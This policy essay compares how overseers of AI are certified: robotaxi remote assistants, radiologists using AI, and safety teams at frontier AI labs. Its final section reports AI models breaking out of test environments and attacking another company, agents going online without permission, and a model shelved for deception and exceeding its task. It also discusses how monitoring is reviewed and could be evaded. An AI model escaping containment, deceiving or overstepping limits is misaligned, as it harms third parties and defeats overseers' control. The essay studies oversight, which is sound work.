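Markey published the findings on 31 March with a letter to the federal road safety regulator (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He called for federal oversight of remote staff (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Buddy Carter, a House Republican, has also raised concerns. A California bill, SB 1246, would require remote staff to be in the United States and hold a California driver's licence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This would exclude assistants in the Philippines and anyone in Arizona who has only an Arizona licence.

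### Whether to license the person or the company

Markey's office argues that remote staff influence how vehicles behave on US roads, so they should have to prove that they know the rules there. The school bus case could support this, because an assistant who had never learned the American rules on school buses might well tell a car to keep going. But the assistant may instead have known the rule and overlooked the sign, or seen an out-of-date image. A US driver's licence would help only if the assistant didn't know the rule.

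A better argument for individual licences is that they follow people from job to job. Uber fired nine drivers for using their phones but couldn't stop another company from hiring them, whereas a state could have withdrawn their licences. A personal licence might also make it easier for an assistant to refuse to handle more vehicles than she can manage, since she could lose her livelihood if something went wrong.

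The case for licensing the company is that it controls most of what makes oversight work. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and the remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe in combination. The Tempe crash supports licensing the company, because Uber decided how many people sat in the car, whether anyone watched the video and when the car would brake.

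During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. If 70 remote assistants had been on duty and each stop had needed two minutes of help, each assistant would have had about 46 minutes of continuous work. Better certification of the assistants wouldn't have shortened the queue much.

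California already requires companies to have permits, and it has shown that revoking one can be effective. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. It may be more willing to act now that it can limit a company's fleet or hours, or require a person in the vehicle.

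But the Cruise case also shows how much a regulator can depend on the company for its evidence. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal bad oversight quickly. Suppose wrong advice from remote assistants causes one serious crash every 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so it would have one about every six months. A company that drives 100,000 miles a week would have one every 19 years.

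A regulator could measure remote assistance more directly by requiring seeded-error tests as a condition of the company's licence. The regulator would choose the recorded scenes, such as a school bus with its stop sign out, and see the assistants' scores. It would also get data on how often vehicles request help and how long they wait for it. This would test individual assistants without the state having to examine each one, and a company that ignored bad results would lose its licence.

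Safety drivers and remote drivers should have individual licences as well, because they can control the vehicle directly and people should face more scrutiny when more depends on them. A safety driver's licence should depend on random checks of the video from her car. However, stricter rules for remote drivers give companies a reason to call their staff remote assistants. Waymo says some of its US staff can prompt a stopped vehicle to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, though they have done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The licence requirement should depend on what someone can make the vehicle do, whatever her job title.

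## Clinicians using AI, certified by boards and hospitals

Companies largely decide for themselves what makes a good remote assistant, because the job is so new. Doctors, by contrast, have set standards for one another for more than a century. The profession itself is therefore a fourth candidate for certifying overseers, after regulators, licensed auditors and protected internal teams. A profession here means an occupation whose members set its standards, examine newcomers and discipline colleagues, mostly through bodies they run themselves.

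Many doctors already oversee AI. A radiologist, for example, may read a scan on which an AI system has marked a possible tumour. She has to decide whether the mark is right and whether the system missed anything.

### Three layers of approval

A US radiologist needs a licence from a state medical board, which is usually made up mostly of doctors. The licence lets her practise medicine in that state but isn't specific to radiology. The American Board of Radiology (ABR), a private nonprofit, certifies that she has met the standard for her specialty. The law doesn't require this certificate, though many hospitals do.

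Each hospital then decides which procedures a doctor may perform there, a permission known as privileges. It normally takes advice from its own medical staff, who may be the doctor's friends or rivals. The American Medical Association's ethics opinion *Staff Privileges* says the decision should be based on training, experience and demonstrated competence, not on friendships, antagonisms or fear of competition.

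State boards generally renew licences without another exam. The ABR does keep testing people. From 2002 it issued only ten-year certificates, and in 2019 it replaced the ten-yearly exam with a continuing online assessment, according to the American College of Radiology's *History of Medical Certification*. (The College, or ACR, is the main professional society for US radiologists and is separate from the ABR.)

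### What each layer asks about AI

State medical boards regulate doctors, not the tools they use. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which advises the boards, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The policy holds doctors responsible for harm from the AI they use. It recommends courses on AI but does not recommend a test.

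Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why, and one who overrides it should document the reason and be ready to defend it. Overriding therefore takes a little more work, which could discourage it, as Sterz and colleagues feared.

In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to draft recommendations for state boards on matters including doctors' qualifications and oversight duties. The group will concentrate on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). State boards may not get to decide whether such systems are used. Utah went ahead with a trial of AI that renews prescriptions although its medical licensing board had called for its suspension, according to a letter from 11 organisations that Public Citizen published.

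The American Board of Radiology (ABR) tests radiologists' knowledge of AI. Its *2026 Noninterpretive Skills Study Guide* covers how models learn, how their performance can drift, and automation bias. But the exams don't test how well a candidate uses an AI tool. In *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI*, the ABR says practice varies too much across thousands of hospitals for it to reasonably set a standard level of skill. It plans to test this once AI is an expected part of effective practice.

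The American College of Radiology (ACR) has the most detailed requirements. Its council approved a standard for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting (ACR, 2026). The text put to the council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could do the same work without the AI. The physician must also be trained on the particular system and able to judge whether its output is valid. Under the text, practices should log this training, repeat it after every new version, and record when users accept or override the AI. The text includes no test of users, and the ACR doesn't intend it as a legal standard of care.

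Radiology sites can earn the American College of Radiology's (ACR) ARCH-AI badge by attesting that they meet its requirements (*ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI*). The ACR hopes to replace the badge with formal accreditation, including peer review, in about 2027. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* says accreditation must wait until there are technical standards and enough expert reviewers. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* says the council is expected to approve the program in spring 2027.

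Hospitals can also seek a voluntary certificate that the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, launched in June 2026 (Hooper Lundy, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026). It covers governance, data, bias, monitoring, and staff education, but not individual AI products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn it. Patients there can be fairly sure that someone has reviewed how the hospital manages AI, but the certificate doesn't measure how many AI errors their own radiologist would catch.

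*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that, with so many bodies involved, it is still unclear who in the US should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong.

### Screening mammograms with AI

The best evidence from breast screening suggests that AI does not make qualified radiologists much worse at their jobs. If it did, a new certificate would be urgently needed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a Swedish trial that randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and helped them detect cancers.

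| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI support raised the number of these cancers by more than about 18 percent. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

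The trial didn't compare radiologists who held an AI certificate with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show whether a certificate would have helped. But it does suggest that a screening programme with qualified radiologists and an equally good AI system shouldn't wait for one. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. If that difference is real, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 100 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waited. (Some of those cancers might never have caused harm.)

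An existing licence and board certificate may therefore be enough to start using a system that has done well in a trial like this one. They are weaker evidence that a particular radiologist can oversee it well. The trial measured what radiologists and AI achieved together, and the average can be high even if some radiologists accept nearly everything the AI suggests, or if they perform worse on cases the AI gets wrong, as in the knee MRI study. Each radiologist's judgment also matters more when the AI sends her a mammogram that nobody else will read.

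### Colonoscopies after AI

Doctors who work with AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the AI was available only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

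The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

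However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and the use of AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

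The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period give another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent from before the AI arrived, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that lost skill explains the low rate without AI. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time, one would expect both rates to be low. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

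Other specialists disagree about how worried to be. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, treated that study's results as reassuring. So the Polish study is a good reason to check whether skills are fading, but it doesn't establish that they are.

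### How often to test again

If the drop was real, it happened within about three months. An exam every ten years would be far too infrequent to catch it promptly, and even a yearly exam could leave patients with a less capable doctor for most of a year.

Loss of unaided skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or misses something. It also creates a problem for the ACR's definition of a qualified user. A radiologist who could do the work without AI when the hospital bought the system may have lost that ability a year later, and her training log would look the same.

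A hospital could check doctors' routine colonoscopy results for a drop in their unaided detection rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, it would need about 825 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 825 unaided ones from afterwards. In a department of 19 doctors, that is about 43 per doctor in each period. A single doctor might need a year or more to do enough, and the hospital would have to keep switching the AI off to get unaided results.

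For individual radiologists, a test on old scans with known answers would be quicker. If a mammogram takes a minute to read, 200 mammograms take less than three and a half hours, compared with at least 33 hours for Nevada's draft rulings. Some scans should come with the AI's output, including planted errors, and some without. The hospital could reasonably run the first test before the AI arrives and the second about three months later. If unaided scores don't fall, it could move to yearly tests, with a short extra one when an update changes how the system fails.

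### What the profession is good at

Doctors can judge whether a colleague missed something obvious or something most doctors would have missed. They also have better ways to discover missed diagnoses than lenders have to discover wrongly refused loans. A woman whose cancer is missed at screening will often be diagnosed later, and the hospital can then review the original scan.

The adenoma detection rate is a good example of a professional standard based on results. Budzyń and colleagues note that patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected from cancer. A similar measure would be very useful to certifiers of AI overseers.

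It would be useful to know whether board certification predicts patient outcomes in the same way. But if certified doctors' patients did better, the reason might be that those doctors work in better hospitals or treat healthier people. The result also wouldn't show that certified doctors are good at catching AI errors, since the ABR doesn't yet test the clinical use of AI. A more direct study would check whether radiologists who catch more planted errors go on to miss fewer cancers.

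Doctors also face serious penalties. A state medical board can take away a doctor's right to practise anywhere in the state, while a UK bank that refuses to certify an employee takes away one role, and she may find another elsewhere.

### Protecting colleagues and keeping out rivals

A severe penalty does little if nobody reports the problem. The ABR's study guide includes a duty to report illegal or unethical conduct and to help discipline colleagues who fall short. Candidates can learn this for the exam and still find it very hard to report a friend, particularly one whose patients haven't complained. FSMB's 2024 policy mentions the possibility of using AI to help move from a "reactive to a proactive system".

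Even a good measure doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a large trial in which around a quarter of endoscopists, all presumably licensed, didn't reach the recommended detection rate.

Monitoring can also miss the errors that matter most for oversight, the AI mistakes that clinicians fail to catch. The ACR's Assess-AI registry compares an AI system's outputs with labels drawn from radiologists' reports and lets hospitals investigate disagreements. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a brain bleed, the registry doesn't flag the case. If a radiologist accepted every output, the AI would appear highly accurate. The registry is meant to monitor AI systems rather than people, but a hospital that used it to judge its radiologists would reward automation bias. Such a hospital should have someone re-read a random sample of cases where the AI and the radiologist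 agree.

Doctors may also be too strict with outsiders. The ACR's definition of a qualified user excludes anyone who isn't a physician, even someone good at spotting the AI's mistakes. This is partly sensible, because somebody has to take over when the system fails. But the ACR, which drafted model legislation on qualified users in 2024, represents radiologists, who would gain if the law reserved this work for them. A legislature should ask for test results before adopting the definition, because people with narrower training might do some checking tasks just as well.

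### Slow standards

Leaders of the ABR acknowledge that people generally expect specialty boards to "stay the course" (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026, *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*). The ABR announced in 2023, after a two-year study, that it would bring back its oral exam, and the exam will return in 2028, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches resources to prep for ABR oral exams*. A hospital might replace its AI system several times in the roughly seven years between the start of the study and the exam's return.

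Some of this caution is justified, because an exam that can end a career should be fair and candidates need time to prepare. The ABR is also right that hospitals use AI too differently for one national test of skill. But those differences are a reason to test radiologists where they work, on the system they use, rather than not at all.

Hospital privileges are the natural way to certify clinicians who use AI, because they are already local and specific to a procedure. A hospital could require a radiologist to pass a test before she reads mammograms alone with a particular AI system, and could withdraw that privilege without ending her career. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) already links AI to credentialing by including medical staff credentialing in the chief medical officer's part of reviewing a hospital's AI policy.

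The extra work might be modest. The ACR's standard already has radiologists try out a new system on local cases before the hospital relies on it, and the hospital could set some of those cases aside to test the rest of its staff.

A hospital that ran the whole certification process alone would have the same conflict of interest as a UK bank certifying its own employees, because it bought the AI partly to get through more scans. The ACR could set the pass mark, and radiologists from another hospital could re-test a sample of those who passed. The re-testers should come from far enough away that they don't work with the candidates or compete with them for patients.

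## AI companies' safety teams, outside auditors and boards

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have so far mostly checked themselves. A hospital can ask radiologists from another hospital to re-test its staff, but AI companies can't easily do the same because most people with the right experience work for their rivals. In September 2026, six of the companies promised the White House that they would check themselves more systematically, with an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

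Overseers at these companies watch models during training and testing, decide whether an alert is serious, and can stop a test. Their mistakes can harm people who have never used the model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environments and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and xAI is part of SpaceX.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

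1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

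The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Due by | Each company's promise |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
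| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. If the auditor helps write the standards, it will later judge its own advice, but a company that writes them alone can choose standards it already meets.

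The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". The promises may have some force, because a company that missed a public deadline would have to explain itself to journalists and customers, but a company could keep all of them and still use a weak auditor.

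### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks.

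Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from rules requiring accredited assessors. That is a reason to be careful about Desai's remedies, such as minimum qualifications, but the accord does have the gaps Desai points out.

It is hard to say who qualifies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, presumably does, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". But an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

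*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

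Applying the accountants' rules strictly could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, since the field is small and they tend to know one another. A more realistic rule would make evaluators disclose these ties and have someone without them review a sample of the work. Evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem. Even an honest evaluator with no friends at the company can't do much if the company can end the evaluator's access after a bad report.

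The industry may be allowed to fill these gaps itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that task force chair Jay Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but the companies would write the rules for their own examiners. They would presumably also choose and pay those examiners, as Gujarat's factories did.

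None of the four layers includes a test of overseers. The internal team has to check that monitoring and detection work as intended, which could reasonably include checking the people who respond to alerts. But a company could meet this commitment by confirming only that the software sends alerts and that somebody is on duty to read them.

### A model that failed its company's tests

Internal safety teams can affect what a company releases. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not quite meet the company's safety standards, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more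 likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

This is better evidence than a policy document because the company gave up something it wanted. OpenAI's staff also found the problem before the model's public release, which an outside auditor without access to unreleased models could not have done.

But the decision came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states to preserve documents. Releasing a model that had failed its tests would have been a large legal and commercial risk. The safety team might have had less influence a year earlier, when outsiders were watching less closely. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. An internal team will find it easier to stop a model if a replacement is nearly ready.

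We also can't tell from one refusal how many models passed that should have failed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders might never have learned about the test results.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

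Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published this account, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reproduces it.

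According to *OpenAI received staff warnings before its AI ran out of control* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese report on the Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

OpenAI also published a technical report on the attack, summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. The on-call staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen AI agents going online without permission. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

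The on-call staff were overseers, and their decision illustrates why somebody should test overseers. They noticed the alert but misjudged how serious it was. A certificate might have helped if it had required them to practise on realistic alerts and had shown that they tended to dismiss dangerous ones. It would have helped less if they didn't know what the other team had seen in May, or if they thought that stopping a test would annoy executives who wanted it finished. It isn't clear from the public account which of these was true.

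Hindsight also makes the two employees' emails look more decisive than they may have seemed at the time. A large AI company must get many internal warnings, and journalists naturally report the ones that came true. If staff had sent 200 similar warnings that year and 195 had come to nothing, the executives' mistake would be more understandable than if they had received only the five that came true. But the answer described in the emails was about the schedule, and an executive with good reasons to think the monitoring was adequate would presumably have given them.

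A company could make such cases easier to judge by logging every warning, who decided how to respond, and why. The board committee and the outside auditor could then read a random sample of these records, including warnings the press never reported.

### What METR learned from a fuller report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report in which it argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",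 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A finding that an AI model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops being valid as models improve. It also gives little assurance that the overseers are competent, because such a model could do little harm even if they were not.

The reviewers read a confidential version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold examples, since a detailed account of what its monitoring missed could help someone evade it, but the omission still gives readers the wrong impression. If a company catches 12 of 20 serious incidents and publishes ten of the 20, including nine that it caught, readers will estimate that it catches 90 percent,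 although the true figure is 60 percent.

METR's reviewers had only the confidential report to work from, so they could correct for what Anthropic had withheld from the public but not for anything it had left out of both the public and confidential versions. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

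Anthropic has since given METR much more access. From October, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of Anthropic's August report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR had the private version and a lot of other confidential data. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this conclusion, although Anthropic probably didn't entirely welcome it.

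The public gained less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the evidence they can't see, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check that reading without Anthropic publishing its secrets.

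### What protects an internal team

Employees usually have more access than outside evaluators, but they also have more to lose. There are several kinds of protection, and a team may have some without the others.

The most obvious issue is job security. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms. They also argued that the company was still writing the relevant policies during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak had been the technical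 contact for METR.

An outsider can't tell who is right, and both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in defending what they did. A company also has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But the colleagues who remain may not know which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired, and the letter warns that this uncertainty will make them afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing clear rules for staff, as the researchers ask. It could also require the independent board committee to approve any dismissal from a safety team. The committee could review the confidential evidence that neither side can publish.

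A safety team also needs a budget that its critics don't control. After Boeing reorganised its certifying unit, managers could still retaliate through pay. An AI company could similarly deny its safety team staff and computing power without removing anyone from their job. If the board committee set the team's budget and its leaders' pay, an executive with a release date to meet would have less influence over both.

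The team's access has to include records that make the company look bad, such as missed alerts and rejected warnings. The team should be able to get these records without asking the people whose work it is checking.

A direct line to the board is less useful if the board can ignore the warnings it receives. Even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI staff warned senior leaders and the board that outsiders could too easily obtain the company's secrets, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Reuters relied on five unnamed people, and the board may have acted in ways they didn't see. Still, the committee should have to answer each warning in writing by a fixed date, so that the team and the auditor can see what it decided.

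The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring seem to have lacked the power to delay anything. A company would accept a temporary hold more easily than a full veto, which a cautious safety team could use to block a product indefinitely. The team could, for example, stop a test or a release for two weeks. Only the board committee could lift the hold early, and it would have to give written reasons that the outside auditor would see. The team would sometimes delay a safe model, but a two-week delay does little harm compared with an attack on another company.

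Finally, staff need a legal way to raise concerns with someone outside the company. Otherwise, if the executives and the board are both wrong, staff can only accept their decision, resign or break their own confidentiality agreements.

### Data protection officers and whistleblower laws

EU law already gives most of these protections to one kind of internal checker, the data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies to appoint one, as well as companies whose main business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. The officer monitors whether the organisation follows data protection law and advises it on risky projects. Nobody may tell the officer how to do this work.

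Whistleblower laws protect a person who reports a problem rather than a position inside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some safety staff at frontier AI developers since January 2026.

| Part of protection | EU data protection officer | Safety staff under California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Security of employment | The employer can't dismiss or penalise her for doing the job | The employer can't retaliate for a protected report |
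| Budget | The employer must provide the resources she needs | Not covered |
| Access | She must have access to personal data and how the organisation uses it | Not covered |
| Line to the board | She reports directly to the highest level of management | Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel and update directors quarterly |
| Power to delay | None | None |
| Legal route to outsiders | She is the regulator's contact point and can consult it | Staff can report to the state attorney general or federal authorities |

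The data protection officer is the better model for an internal team because she gets resources and access before anything goes wrong. But the employer still chooses her and can overrule her advice. When European data protection authorities examined the role together in 2023, they also found that some officers lacked the resources, independence or real reporting line to top management that the rules require.

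California's law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to a manager or the authorities. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those who can receive these reports, so an employee who shares confidential information with an evaluator may have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

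The law also wouldn't have solved the problem that the two OpenAI employees describe. They complain that executives ignored them, not that anyone punished them. A whistleblower law can make it safer to warn an executive, but the executive can still carry on with the test.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A worker can report directly to an authority, and if her employer then treats her badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. This protection could eventually matter a great deal for ordinary overseers, such as a loan officer who reports that her bank put untrained people in charge of checking its credit-scoring system. But the duty to assign competent overseers doesn't apply to such systems until December 2027, so for now she would probably have no breach of that duty to report.

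### Whether a team can certify its own oversight

The people who oversee models know the most about what a serious alert looks like, but they shouldn't have the final say in certifying one another, even if they have every protection in the table. Those protections reduce outside pressure on a team, but they don't make people good at spotting their own mistakes. If OpenAI's on-call staff had written a test in early June, they might well have marked letting a similar evaluation continue as the correct answer.

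They would also have practical reasons to be lenient. In a team of 12 that covers nights and weekends, failing four people would mean 50 percent more shifts for each of the other eight.

EU law has a similar rule for data protection officers, who can have other duties as long as these don't create a conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a conflict can arise if an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, since the officer would then be monitoring their own decisions.

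The accord's second layer fits this principle if the company keeps the internal team separate from the people who run the controls. The team could then test overseers with drills, sending them realistic alerts, some dangerous and some harmless, and recording which ones they escalate. It could run these drills often and cheaply because it already has access to the systems. A small company without enough people for two separate teams would have to bring in someone from outside.

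An outside auditor should still write some of the drills, because an internal team can unintentionally make them too easy. Suppose the overseers escalate 45 of the 50 dangerous alerts in the company's own drills but only 30 of 50 in the auditor's. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance, and the board committee should ask why the company's drills were easier.

Embedded evaluators can run into the same problem as the internal team. METR's staff at Anthropic are useful partly because they see how the company works from day to day, and the company may well start asking them how to improve its monitoring. Their advice would probably be good, but someone else would then have to test whether it made the overseers better at their jobs.

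## How the certifiers compare, and how settings change the answer

In most of the arrangements in the table below, the company that employs the people or builds the product being checked pays for the checks, and often carries them out.

| Case | Who writes the standard? | Who examines? | Who pays? | Who can withdraw approval? | Who answers for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers under the EU AI Act | EU law in general terms, the deployer in detail | The deployer, if anyone | The deployer | The deployer | Mainly the deployer |
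| US reactor operators | NRC | NRC for the first operating test, the plant owner for later ones | The plant owner | NRC | The operator and the plant owner |
| US airline pilots | FAA | Check pilots who work for the airline | The airline | FAA | The pilot and the airline |
| Boeing aircraft | FAA | Boeing's unit, sometimes the FAA | Boeing | FAA | Boeing |
| Certified staff at UK banks | Regulators in general terms, the bank in detail | The bank | The bank | The bank | The bank and a named senior manager |
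| Gujarat's factories, new system | The state | A randomly assigned auditor | A central pool | The state can disqualify the auditor | The factory for pollution, the auditor for a false report |
| Largest AI developers, FRONTIER Act | Congress in general terms, the IVO in detail | The IVO | The developer | The Under Secretary can revoke the IVO's licence | Mainly the developer |
| Remote staff for California's driverless vehicles | The state for driving records, the company for the rest | The company | The company | The DMV can revoke the company's permit | Mainly the company |
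| US radiologists | American Board of Radiology | The board, then the hospital | The radiologist, for the board's exam | The board, the state medical board or the hospital | Mainly the radiologist |
| AI companies under the White House Accord | The company | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company | Nobody outside the company | The company |

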